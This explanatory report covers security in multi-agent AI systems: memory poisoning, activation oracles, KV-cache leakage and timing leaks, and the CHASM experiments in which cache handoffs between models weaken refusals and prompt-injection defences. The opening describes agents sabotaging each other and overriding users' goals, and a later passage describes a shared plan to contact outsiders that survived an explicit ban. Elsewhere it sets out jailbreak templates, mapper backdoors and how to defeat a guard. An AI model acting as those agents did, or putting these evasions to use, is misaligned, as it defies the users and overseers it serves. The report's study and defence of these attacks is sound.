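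The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, so harm could occur before the truce. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Such a truce ends the sabotage, but the agents decide without consulting the users that two of the three won't get what they asked for.

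Anthropic based the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but the test was harsh because it included three directly contradictory instructions and agents could lock each other out. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would fight in an ordinary project.

### Separate stores and workspaces

Giving each agent its own copy of the program, and an account with no power over the other agents, would have prevented most of this sabotage. A person would then have decided which version to use. Separate memories would stop one agent's poisoned note from reaching the rest. But agents separated in these ways can no longer build on one another's work.

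Two other experiments in Anthropic's report suggest that how much agents lose by working separately depends on the task. In one, 45 agents on Mythos Preview shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in software, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and could search only certain directories. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. In the other experiment, groups of agents built a game in a shared repository. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, while those on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got their changes accepted. All the games were poor, so the experiment can't show how much separation reduced their quality. Separation probably does little harm when a job divides into independent parts, and more when the parts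 depend on each other.

The security of an agent's memory depends more on who can write to it than on where it is stored. *SuperLocalMemory* keeps the memory on the user's machine, so no remote agent can write to it unless the user starts the tool that allows this. But the user's own agent can still read a malicious page and save its content to memory.

Filtering entries also has drawbacks. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites research in which containment made agents safer but stopped some of their authorised work. It also cites a detector that was accurate in offline tests but raised a false alarm almost every time legitimate use followed the same pattern as an attack.

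### Recorded origin, expiry and rollback

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a proposed defence for memory shared by several agents, uses entries labelled with their scope, origin, current status and the earlier entries they came from. Software could use these labels to refuse to treat anything from a web page as an instruction. A model could also learn which sources to distrust, but only if it knows who sent each report, and models vary in how well they do this. In an Anthropic test, agents chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, the Sonnet models chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 about 85 per cent.

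The label has to come from software that the agents can't alter, since Anthropic's agents disguised their code as a rival's. Even an accurate label may point to the wrong culprit, as in Google's ADK repository, where the planted comments did come from adk-bot. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack that gets past origin checks without any false statements. One agent posts a true description of its user's preference, and a second agent's memory software saves it as the preference of the second agent's user. To prevent this, the record would have to include whom a fact is about as well as who supplied it.

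Expiry limits how long a bad entry can stay in memory. If the Gemini town had deleted outside messages after a day, its agent could not have found the address 46 hours later. But agents also copy what they read. In the DeepSeek town, any note that repeated the shutdown story would have had a new date, so an expiry rule would have to count from the date of the original source. Expiry would also delete the long-lived facts that make memory useful, such as how a project builds its software. A sensible compromise might be to delete unreviewed outside content quickly and keep whatever a person has confirmed.

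Rollback restores an earlier version. Code repositories already offer this, because they record each change and the account that made it. In a memory store it is harder, since agents write new entries on the basis of old ones. Suppose 1 per cent of entries are poisoned and each new entry draws on ten old ones, picked independently. The share of new entries with at least one poisoned source is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

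If the next generation draws on those in the same way, about 63 per cent of it has a poisoned ancestor. Deleting every descendant would destroy a lot of sound material, but deleting only the original would leave its copies in place. These numbers are invented, and overlap between real entries would change them, but they show why operators need to catch a bad entry early.

Researchers seem not to have measured how well expiry or rollback works against memory poisoning, or how much useful memory would be lost. Changing the agents' instructions is no substitute for either. In Emergence AI's Claude town, a shared plan to contact people outside the simulation survived four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' standing instructions. The plan could have survived in the agents' notes and old messages. Rollback also can't reverse what agents have already done outside the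 store. In the coding example, deleting the poisoned note would leave the malicious package installed on the test server.

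## What can one model learn by reading another's internal state?

Activations and caches can reveal more than an agent's notes, because a model also computes with information that it never puts into words. Suppose the company behind the coding assistant suspects that the assistant's subagent obeys instructions on web pages. The subagent's summaries show no sign of this, so the company records its activations while it processes a page and has a second model answer questions about them. But an outsider who obtained those activations, or the subagent's KV cache, could try to recover the source code the subagent was working on.

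### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain questions about activations. Each oracle was a copy of the model it would inspect, the subject model, with an adapter that the researchers trained. They used about a million examples, each with recorded activations, a question and the correct answer. Some questions were about the subject's standing instructions, such as the tone it was told to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after those whose activations were recorded. This last type needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like from ordinary text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, took only ten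 hours on one data-centre chip.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer from which the activations came, one placeholder token for each recorded vector, and a question. The oracle processes this prompt through its second layer as usual. At each placeholder i, the software then adds the recorded vector vᵢ to the oracle's own vector hᵢ:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + |hᵢ| · vᵢ / |vᵢ|

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of the recorded vector, vᵢ, but gives it the same length as the oracle's own vector, hᵢ. If hᵢ has length 40 and vᵢ has length 200, the software shrinks vᵢ to length 40 before adding it. One oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers without a separate adjustment for each layer. The remaining layers run normally, and the oracle writes its answer as text.

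In one test, the researchers used 20 copies of the open model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any of these copies. In another test, the subject models learned facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, and then received a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14 per cent of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time. These rates are low, but they show that an oracle can read information that exists only in the subject's weights.

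Researchers have begun to use oracles to check models whose behaviour may depend on whether they are being watched. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. Researchers ask the question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, because an oracle may favour the option listed last.

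An oracle does not change the subject model by reading it, because the software adds the subject model's vectors to the oracle's own activations. But Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, point out that activation steering uses the same kind of addition to change what a running model does. The added vector might be chosen to make the model more careful, but an attacker could choose one that makes it less careful.

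An auditing tool needs permission to read the subject model's activations but not to write to them, and operators should grant the two permissions separately. If one interface allows both, anyone who compromises the tool can also steer the model it audits. The tool needs some protection too, because its input comes from a model that may be compromised.

### When an oracle is wrong

An oracle that finds one secret word in five is useful only if the auditor can tell which answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues had four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion weights, name a secret word and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones for any of the four. One oracle, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", gave a rating of 100 to both a right answer and a wrong one. On average, this oracle's ratings were higher when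 it was wrong.

Asking the same question many times works better. In the "blue" example, the researchers sampled 20 answers each time, and the most common answer made up 75 per cent of them when it was right and 10 per cent when it was wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the items passed. At those rates, the filter also discards roughly three fifths of the correct answers.

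An auditor with a list of possible answers can get better results by having the oracle score each one. This raised accuracy for every oracle that Torrielli and colleagues tested, and in the best case more than doubled it. But someone looking for unknown misbehaviour seldom has such a list. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For one model, the oracle was right 41 per cent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the layers, and 6 per cent with activations from the middle. An auditor who had tried only the middle might have concluded that the model was hiding nothing.

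An oracle can also give a correct answer that reveals nothing beyond the subject's input. Bauer and colleagues describe text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs that input from the activations and answers from the reconstructed text. In the coding example, the oracle might work out that the page says to install a package and report that the subagent is "thinking about installing a package". The company could have learned as much by reading the page. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on questions about what the subject would write next, since the answers should not be in the text so far. Their oracles became more specific and invented less, but still made up details frequently. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes checking each claim in an explanation against the source text, which at least catches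 inventions about the input.

Training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word did so 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word only 35 per cent.

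A simple statistical test could still find the word inside the oracle, which had learned not to report it. This is plausibly because the word was present throughout training, whether or not a question concerned it, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. The study covers one small model and five words, but it gives auditors a reason to keep an oracle trained on a clean base model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and to compare its answers with those of any specialised oracle.

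### Recovering a prompt from a cache

An eavesdropper who has only the cache aims to recover the text from it through text inversion, which is a nuisance to an auditor who already has the text.

Baser and colleagues tested how much of a prompt an observer could recover from a cache that a mapper had converted. The observer sees the cache in transit or in storage and knows only the target model, which is public. At the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position, because the model has not yet mixed in information from other tokens. The observer can therefore match each position to the nearest token in the vocabulary. Rasymas's software relied on the same property to help a target model find exact details.

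The researchers made up 500 private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields. With the standard mapper between two Qwen models, the observer recovered 94.6 per cent of all tokens and every field of every record exactly. The mappers for Llama models preserved names and diagnoses but lost most strings of digits.

Leaving out the lowest layer doesn't prevent leakage. Small decoders trained on public text recovered between 51 and 86 per cent of tokens from deeper layers of the Qwen caches. Baser and colleagues argue that the method inherently leaks text, since a mapper is useful only if it reproduces the target's own keys and values, which encode the tokens. The argument is even stronger for an unconverted cache. Operators should therefore restrict access to a cache as strictly as access to the text the model computed it from.

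### Training a sender to hide private input

Sometimes an agent needs to share a cache without revealing everything in it. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) propose changing the cache before it leaves the sender. They call a shared cache unsafe if an adversary can train a decoder that recovers another agent's private input from it. The decoder's reconstruction loss is the average of −log p(private input | shared caches), so it is low when the decoder assigns high probability to the actual input. If the loss is no lower than for a guess made without the caches, they have not helped this decoder recover the input.

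LCGuard trains two opponents in alternation:

decoder: minimise L_rec

sender: minimise L_task − β · L_rec

L_rec is the reconstruction loss, and L_task measures how poorly the agents perform their task. The decoder learns to recover the private input, while the sender learns to prevent this without hurting task performance. β sets the weight given to privacy. The summary formula in the preprint's May 2026 version appears to have the sign of the reconstruction term reversed, but the preprint's prose and training algorithm both describe the objective given here.

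The main test on Qwen3-4B ran four agents in sequence on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether agents respect privacy in context. A model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the private input.

| Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain cache sharing) | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Training agents not to disclose private data in their output | 0.845 | 0.612 | 0.700 |
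| Random noise added to the cache | 0.332 | 0.285 | 0.420 |
| LCGuard, each agent trained separately | 0.259 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| LCGuard, all agents trained together | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

Teaching agents not to reveal secrets barely helped, because a secret stays in an agent's cache even if the agent never mentions it. Adding noise hid the private input but also destroyed much of the information the next agent needed. Training all the LCGuard senders together worked better than training them one by one, presumably because an adversary who sees several caches can combine the small amounts of private information left in each.

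The exact figures may be unreliable. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the preprint lists the same attack success and helpfulness, to three decimals, on two different benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if they were measured separately. The gap between plain sharing and LCGuard is large for every model, but independent researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone relied on its size.

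### Why a stronger decoder may still succeed

A low success rate describes the decoder as much as the cache. In general, a decoder's reconstruction loss has two parts:

L_rec = H(s | m) + gap

H(s | m) is the uncertainty about the private input s that would remain for the best possible reader of the shared caches m. The gap, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using this decoder instead of the best possible reader. The sender can raise the total loss by removing information, which increases H(s | m), or by rearranging it into a form this decoder reads badly, which increases only the gap. Training rewards both equally, but a better decoder can undo the rearrangement.

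LCGuard's design makes some rearrangement likely. The sender adds a correction to the original keys and values, and this correction passes through a bottleneck a quarter as wide as the vectors. The correction can therefore change each vector in at most a quarter of its independent directions, and the sender transmits the components in the other directions unchanged.

Asif and colleagues tried decoders of three sizes. Attack success rose from 0.285 with the smallest to 0.320 with the middle one and 0.365 with the largest. These figures come from a separate series with a different privacy setting, so only the trend is informative. Even the largest decoder had only four layers, far fewer than the models whose caches it read. A real adversary could use a full language model, collect more examples, or save the caches and attack them later with a better decoder.

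The choice of reader also affects how much can be recovered from unprotected caches. *LatentDx* (2026), a proposal for hospitals to diagnose rare diseases together without exchanging patient records, tested a model that could largely paraphrase prompts from raw caches. The observer in the test by Baser and colleagues recovered exact tokens from converted caches, even though that ought to be harder. Judging by the paraphrases alone would therefore have underestimated the leak.

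*LatentDx* protects patients by compressing the cache into a compact block of numbers before it leaves the hospital. Reconstructions from this block resembled the original less than random text did. Unlike a learned disguise, compression sets a firm limit, because no decoder can recover more information than the block can hold. But even a single vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8 kB, enough in principle for about 2,000 tokens of text. So unless the block is very small, the reconstruction result still depends on the decoder the researchers tried.

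A more convincing test would freeze the sender, then give new teams time to train their own decoders with full knowledge of how the sender works. Even if they all failed, that would be evidence but not proof. A guarantee requires a mathematical limit on the information that leaves the sender, and the noise results in the table above suggest how much such a limit might reduce usefulness.

### Timing leaks in a shared cache

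An attacker may learn something about another customer's prompt without obtaining a cache. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored cache and skip part of the prefill, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share the stored caches, an attacker who receives a fast first token can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

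This reveals only whether a guess was right, so text that is long and unpredictable is fairly safe. The danger is greatest when most of a prompt is standard wording and the private part is short. Suppose a clinic's form always starts the same way and then gives a six-digit patient number. Guessing the whole number could take a million attempts, but confirming it one digit at a time would take at most 60. The attack is harder on real systems. They often store caches in blocks of several tokens, so a guess has to get a whole block right, and network delays can hide a small time saving. Each guess also puts the attacker's text in the cache, so the attacker can't reliably repeat the measurement.

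Baser and colleagues cite two 2025 conference papers on such leaks, one about prompts leaking between customers of a shared server and one about auditing commercial services for prompt caching. They also cite a 2026 preprint that examines the same problem in caches of retrieved documents, which a server can reuse even when the documents are not at the start of a prompt.

Giving each customer a separate cache removes this signal between customers, but the operator then has to process common openings once per customer. The extra processing may be modest for coding agents, because the high reuse that NVIDIA measured came from later calls within a single session, which a separate cache would still serve. It would be larger for a service whose customers all send the same long document. Encrypting the stored caches would not help, since the attacker measures only how long the server takes to answer.

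## Does safety training hold when a model answers from another model's cache?

In a latent handoff, one model writes an answer from a cache that another model computed. The model writing the answer may have had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and sometimes to ignore instructions planted in the material it works on. But during that training it always computed its own cache. In the coding example, the hardened coordinator would have to write the fix from the cheaper subagent's cache.

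### How a mapper converts a cache

Once the mapper has converted the source's cache, the target model processes whatever text is left, sometimes a single token, and starts to answer. Let C_S(x) be the source's cache of a text x, C_T(x) the cache the target would compute for the same text, and M the mapper. The target normally answers from C_T(x). After a handoff it answers from M(C_S(x)), so the mapper should make the two nearly equal:

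M(C_S(x)) ≈ C_T(x)

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found that a linear formula often does this well enough between models of one family. For each layer and KV head of the target, the formula predicts a token's key from the source's keys for the same token:

k̂ = uW + b

Here u is the source's keys from several layers joined end to end, W is a table of weights, and b is a constant. A separate formula of the same kind predicts the value. Models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the software undoes the source's rotation before the conversion and applies the target's afterwards.

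To find W and b, the researchers ran 500 extracts from educational web pages through both models and minimised

Σ |k − (uW + b)|² + λ|W|²

where k is the target's own key and the sum runs over the tokens. The term with λ is a small penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. This method, ridge regression, has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. Fitting took between 47 and 87 minutes on a machine with eight data-centre chips. The finished mappers had 1 to 3.4 billion weights, as many as a small language model.

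Reusing another model's cache saves time. Qwen3-32B took 7 seconds to prefill a text of about 32,000 tokens, while the mapper took 0.28 seconds to convert the cache Qwen3-14B had already computed, which is 25 times faster. The speedup was smaller for short texts and for handoffs to a smaller model. In four of the six model pairs Heo and colleagues tested, the target model kept 73 to 98 per cent of its usual accuracy. In the other two it kept less than half, though Baser and colleagues later got good results from one of these pairs and traced the earlier failure to the handling of the rotation.

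Other mappers work on the same principle. One replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. *CacheBridge* (2026) keeps the formula linear but predicts each head of the target from fewer heads of the source. SwaT, the method Gutfreund describes, uses a small transformer and can connect models from different families, even when they divide text into tokens differently. It is trained to reproduce the target's cache and to make the target likely to continue with the right answer. None of these mappers' objectives includes a term for refusing harmful requests.

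### Why it may matter which model processed the request

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones gives a direction that largely controls refusal. When the researchers removed that direction, chat models answered many harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account because it found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. On either account, refusal depends on the model's internal representation, which a mapper has to reproduce accurately for the target to recognise a harmful request.

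The fitting procedure gives this code no priority, because it weights errors in a key equally, whatever the affected numbers are used for. Heo and colleagues' mapper between the two larger Qwen models accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the target's keys and 65 per cent of the variation in its values. The location of the remaining error mattered. Across pairs of models, the quality of the fit hardly predicted the target's score on a common-sense test, while the similarity of its attention layers' outputs predicted it better. A mapper could therefore preserve what a model needs to answer exam questions while distorting what it needs to refuse.

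The handoff also happens at a bad point for safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. After a handoff, the target writes those tokens when the converted cache is almost all it can attend to. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of harm shows up most clearly at the tokens that mark the start of its own turn. In Baser and colleagues' experiments, the target processed only the last of these tokens itself.

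Defences against prompt injection face a similar difficulty. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains a model on pairs of answers to a text with a planted instruction, so that it prefers the answer that does only what the user asked over the one that obeys the planted instruction. The model's prompt format also has a separate role for untrusted data. This training changes the defended model's weights, but if a subagent has processed a web page, the cache that the defended model reads was computed with the subagent's weights.

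### Harmful requests in 24 settings

In a November 2026 preprint, Baser and colleagues tested handoffs in a framework they call CHASM. They used three pairs of models: Qwen3-14B handing off to Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, and Ministral-3-8B to Ministral-3-14B. For each pair, they tested four types of mapper (ridge, neural network, CacheBridge and SwaT), fitting each type separately on educational web pages and on chat conversations, for a total of 24 settings. The published methods use web pages by default.

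The researchers gave 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to the target model, both alone and through each handoff, and a classifier judged whether each answer complied. The statistical test uses only the requests whose outcome changed with the handoff. If the handoff makes no difference, the number that changed from refusal to compliance (b) should be about equal to the number that changed from compliance to refusal (c).

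| Target model | Complied when working alone | Change with an ordinary source | Change with an untrusted source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 points | +33.3 to +42.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 points | +16.3 to +40.0 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 points | +23.8 to +45.4 points |

With an ordinary source and no attempt to trick the models, compliance with harmful requests rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings. The largest rise was 24.6 percentage points, for Ministral, which went from complying with a quarter of the requests to about half. In seven of the 13 settings, the target also complied significantly more often than the source did alone, so the source's own compliance rate does not fully explain the rise.

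Four of the eight Llama settings became significantly safer, though only two of these improvements held up when the models chose their words with some randomness. None of the four came from refusing everything, since the target still refused safe requests at close to its usual rate. Research on compressing caches has also found that safety can improve or worsen. *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, describes attacks that fail because compression discards part of the malicious request, while *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that aggressive compression can make a model comply with attacks it would otherwise have rejected. An operator can't tell in advance whether a method designed for accuracy will increase or decrease refusals.

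Attackers can add to the effect with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Many are published as templates. Role-play templates succeeded against Qwen 26.4 per cent of the time when it ran alone and 54.7 per cent through the default ridge mapper. The largest gain from any template was 69.2 points, on Llama. Other attackers had the weights of both models and the mapper, and searched automatically for wording that exploited them. They succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against every target through one mapper, compared with at most 65 per cent against the targets alone.

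The untrusted source in the table is a freely available checkpoint whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The researchers replaced the ordinary source with it and left the mapper and the target unchanged. Harmful compliance rose in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 points. It also rose in every setting when they reversed the direction, making the larger model the source.

An attacker who could query the altered checkpoint directly may still prefer a handoff, because the target is usually the more capable model and its answers may be more useful. The operator may also have installed the altered checkpoint by mistake, in which case any user can take advantage of it. One altered version of Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B refused when working alone, and after a handoff Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them. With an altered version from another publisher, Qwen3-32B answered 69 of 145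 such requests.

An ordinary quality check would probably miss the substitution. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen3-32B scored 69.4 per cent with an altered source, compared with 71.2 per cent with the ordinary source through the default ridge mapper. These results are a lower bound on what an attacker who controls the source could do, because the attacker can write any numbers into the cache.

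### Switching models repeatedly

Coding assistants already let users switch models mid-session. With latent handoffs, each switch could convert a cache that another mapper had already converted. Baser and colleagues passed harmful requests back and forth between two models up to six times before asking for an answer. Switching alone significantly raised harmful compliance in 16 of the 24 settings, by as much as 38.8 points.

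Repeated conversion also damaged the models' abilities. After six conversions, every chain had lost at least 28 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and most solved a tenth of the problems or fewer. After three conversions through one type of mapper, Qwen's GSM8K score had fallen from about 91 per cent to 8 per cent, but it still scored 71.2 per cent on MMLU. MMLU requires only one token per answer, so an operator who relied on it would not have noticed the damage.

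Heo and colleagues saw much less damage when they alternated between two Qwen models over ten turns of conversation. The accuracy lost to the mapper grew by at most about a third of a point per turn in either direction. Baser and colleagues' chains were a harsher test because the models wrote nothing between conversions, and some of the damage they saw may be avoidable. Rasymas reports that another mapper, KV-Lingo, keeps quality in long conversations close to normal by converting each segment only once. It is not yet known whether this also preserves refusals.

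### Injected instructions

To test prompt injection, the researchers used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the defence described above, as the main agent and the undefended Llama-3.2-3B as the subagent. The main agent delegated a task in text, and the subagent processed the task and the accompanying data, then returned its cache through a mapper. In 208 tasks, the data contained an instruction to print a harmless phrase. The researchers worded and placed this instruction in eight different ways. They also used 3,000 items from the TaskTracker benchmark, in which a paragraph contains an unrelated task.

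| Model that answered | Model that processed the data | Followed the instruction to print a phrase | Carried out the TaskTracker task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Itself | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Llama-3.2-3B, through the four default mappers | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Llama-3.2-3B, through SwaT fitted on chat | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without a mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |
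| Llama-3.1-8B (undefended) | Itself | 34.7% | 24.8% |

With the default mappers, the defended model was almost as easy to hijack on the phrase test as the undefended one. It did better on TaskTracker, but still carried out several times as many injected tasks as it did alone. With one mapper fitted on chat, the hijack rate on the phrase test was only 1.9 per cent, but in one type of attack the target refused about half of the requests outright, including the user's legitimate task, so the low rate is not evidence of resistance.

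In the coding assistant, the web page could tell the coordinator to install the attacker's package, and the coordinator's hardening might not stop it. The coordinator might be only as robust as the cheapest subagent, even though the company paid for a more robust model. But printing a phrase is much easier than completing an attack with tools, so these rates don't predict how often the coordinator would install the package. A rule requiring a person to approve new packages would work as before.

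Baser and colleagues compared the handoff only with a main agent that reads the data itself, and not with a subagent that returns a written summary, as today's subagents do. The undefended subagent followed 42.7 per cent of the phrase instructions on its own, so it might well pass many of them on in a summary too. The main agent would at least process that summary with its own weights, and the software could mark it as untrusted data. This probably makes text safer than the cache handoff, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

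### Is the missing encoding really the cause?

The rise in harmful compliance doesn't seem to come only from mappers making the target worse at everything, including refusing. Mappers do lower accuracy, by 3 to 14.4 points on MMLU and by up to 46 points on GSM8K. But the settings that lost more accuracy on GSM8K tended to show smaller rises in harmful compliance (a rank correlation of −0.40). An untrusted source also raised compliance by 16 to 48 points more than an ordinary source did through the same mapper.

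The fourth row of the injection table is the best evidence for the role of encoding. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a modified Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers could give it that model's cache without a mapper. The defended model kept nearly all its accuracy, so the cache had not confused it, yet it followed 31.9 per cent of the instructions to print a phrase. Conversion errors can't explain this because there was no conversion. Most of the defence must lie in how the model processes the data, and very little in how it answers afterwards.

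Measurements inside the target also suggest that an untrusted source weakens refusals. Baser and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the last token of harmful prompts, on a scale where 0 is the target's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The three targets scored 0.71 to 0.72 when they worked alone and 0.20 to 0.41 with an untrusted source, so harmful requests were considerably closer to harmless ones on this measure.

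The choice of calibration text also matters, which would not be expected if the missing encoding were the only cause of the loss. In 10 of 12 comparisons, mappers fitted on chat gave jailbreak templates and repeated switching a larger advantage than mappers fitted on web pages. Mapper size does not explain the difference. With the ridge mapper for Qwen, changing the text from web pages to chat raised the success of role-play from 49.7 to 74.8 per cent, while doubling the number of source layers on web pages raised it only to 54.1 per cent. One possible reason is that most chat data consists of ordinary requests with helpful answers, so a mapper fitted on it may make a harmful request look ordinary. However, fitting on chat made an untrusted source more dangerous in only about half of the comparisons. The result is still awkward for operators, since chat is the natural choice for a mapper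 that will serve a chat product.

### Backdoors in the mapper

A mapper is a set of learned weights that has had no safety training, and an operator may get it from someone else. Baser and colleagues report that at least one company fits mappers on data that customers supply. They tested whether an attacker who contributes part of the calibration data could plant a backdoor that turns off the target's refusals when a trigger is present.

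The backdoor worked with the default ridge mapper for Qwen. With the trigger present, harmful compliance rose from 20.8 per cent with a clean mapper to between 38 and 49 per cent, depending on how heavily the attacker weighted the poisoned data. Without the trigger, the target complied with about 13 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 22 per cent with the clean mapper. The fit was almost unchanged and accuracy did not fall. An operator who compared the two mappers without knowing the trigger would therefore prefer the backdoored one.

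Ridge and neural-network mappers were vulnerable in all three families, and so were five of the six SwaT mappers. CacheBridge was the most resistant, apparently because each of its formulas has too few inputs to fit the poisoned examples without changing how it fits the others. In several settings, the attack on CacheBridge also ruined the target's ability to do maths, which would make the attack easy to notice.

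### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues first tried two simpler repairs. On Qwen, adding refusals to the calibration data removed about 60 per cent of the harm that an untrusted source added. VReparo, an existing method that pulls the converted values towards the target's own, worked well against role-play but did not stop an untrusted source.

Their own defence, HandoffGuard, is a small network that corrects the converted cache just before the target uses it. For each training prompt, the researchers recorded how the target replies when it processes the prompt itself. They then trained the guard to minimise

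Σₜ≤₃₂ KL(p_alone(t) ‖ p_guarded(t))

p_alone(t) is the target's probability for token t of the reply without a handoff, and p_guarded(t) is its probability with a corrected cache. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Because the guard is trained to match the target's normal reply rather than a refusal, harmless requests should still get answers. Half of the training used an untrusted source. A stricter version was also trained against small changes to the source's input that made compliance more likely.

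| Target model | Alone | Untrusted source, no guard | Standard guard | Strict guard | Source retrained against the strict guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |

The figures are percentages of HarmBench requests that the target complied with. The standard guard brought all three targets within 4.5 points of their normal compliance rate. It added only 3.6 to 8.2 per cent to the target's own prefill time on long prompts, lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and hardly changed how often the target refused safe requests. The strict guard was safer but less useful, refusing 87.4 per cent of harmless role-play requests on Llama.

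The researchers tested the guard on the same altered checkpoints they had used in training, so these results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. A different mapper could also weaken it. With CacheBridge on Qwen, the strict guard removed only about half of the added harm until the researchers retrained it for that mapper. The standard guard reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 29.6 to 10 per cent, but largely by making the target refuse. It did not restore the target's ability to ignore the planted instruction and do the user's task.

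The last column of the table shows the attack that still succeeds. When an attacker with the guard's weights retrained the source against the guard, the targets complied with 73 to 88 per cent of harmful requests. The same retraining without access to the guard failed on Qwen and Llama, where compliance fell to 12.1 and 9.2 per cent. So the protection depends on keeping the guard's weights secret.

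In the successful attack, the refusal direction stayed as strong as when the target worked alone. The cache led the target to begin its answer by agreeing, and the target continued from that opening. *Minionese* (2026) cites earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Safety training that affects later parts of the answer might help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and made models more robust when an attacker supplied the opening words. Its effect when a model answers from another model's cache is unknown.

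### What an operator can do now

Most systems in use today don't have this problem, because the same model computes a cache and answers from it. The exception is a system whose operator hardens a model with extra training and then lets it reuse caches from the original version. This reuse involves no mapper, but the injection experiment without a mapper shows that the model could still lose the hardening.

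CHASM's exact rates probably won't carry over to large commercial models. The models it tested have between 3 and 32 billion weights, and even when answering alone, they complied with 19 to 30 per cent of the harmful requests. The preprint is new, and the same team built the attacks and the defence. They did not check a sample of the handoff answers by hand, though a second language model confirmed 98 per cent of the clearest differences. The cause seems likely to apply more widely, because safety training changes the weights of the model that receives it and has no effect on a cache that other weights produced.

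Developers of these methods have mostly measured accuracy and speed. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for reusing caches, leaves security to future work. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) lists limits on mapping error among the things still needed before deployment. Before using a mapper, operators should therefore test refusals and injection resistance end to end, and they should repeat the tests after changing the source model, the mapper or the calibration data.

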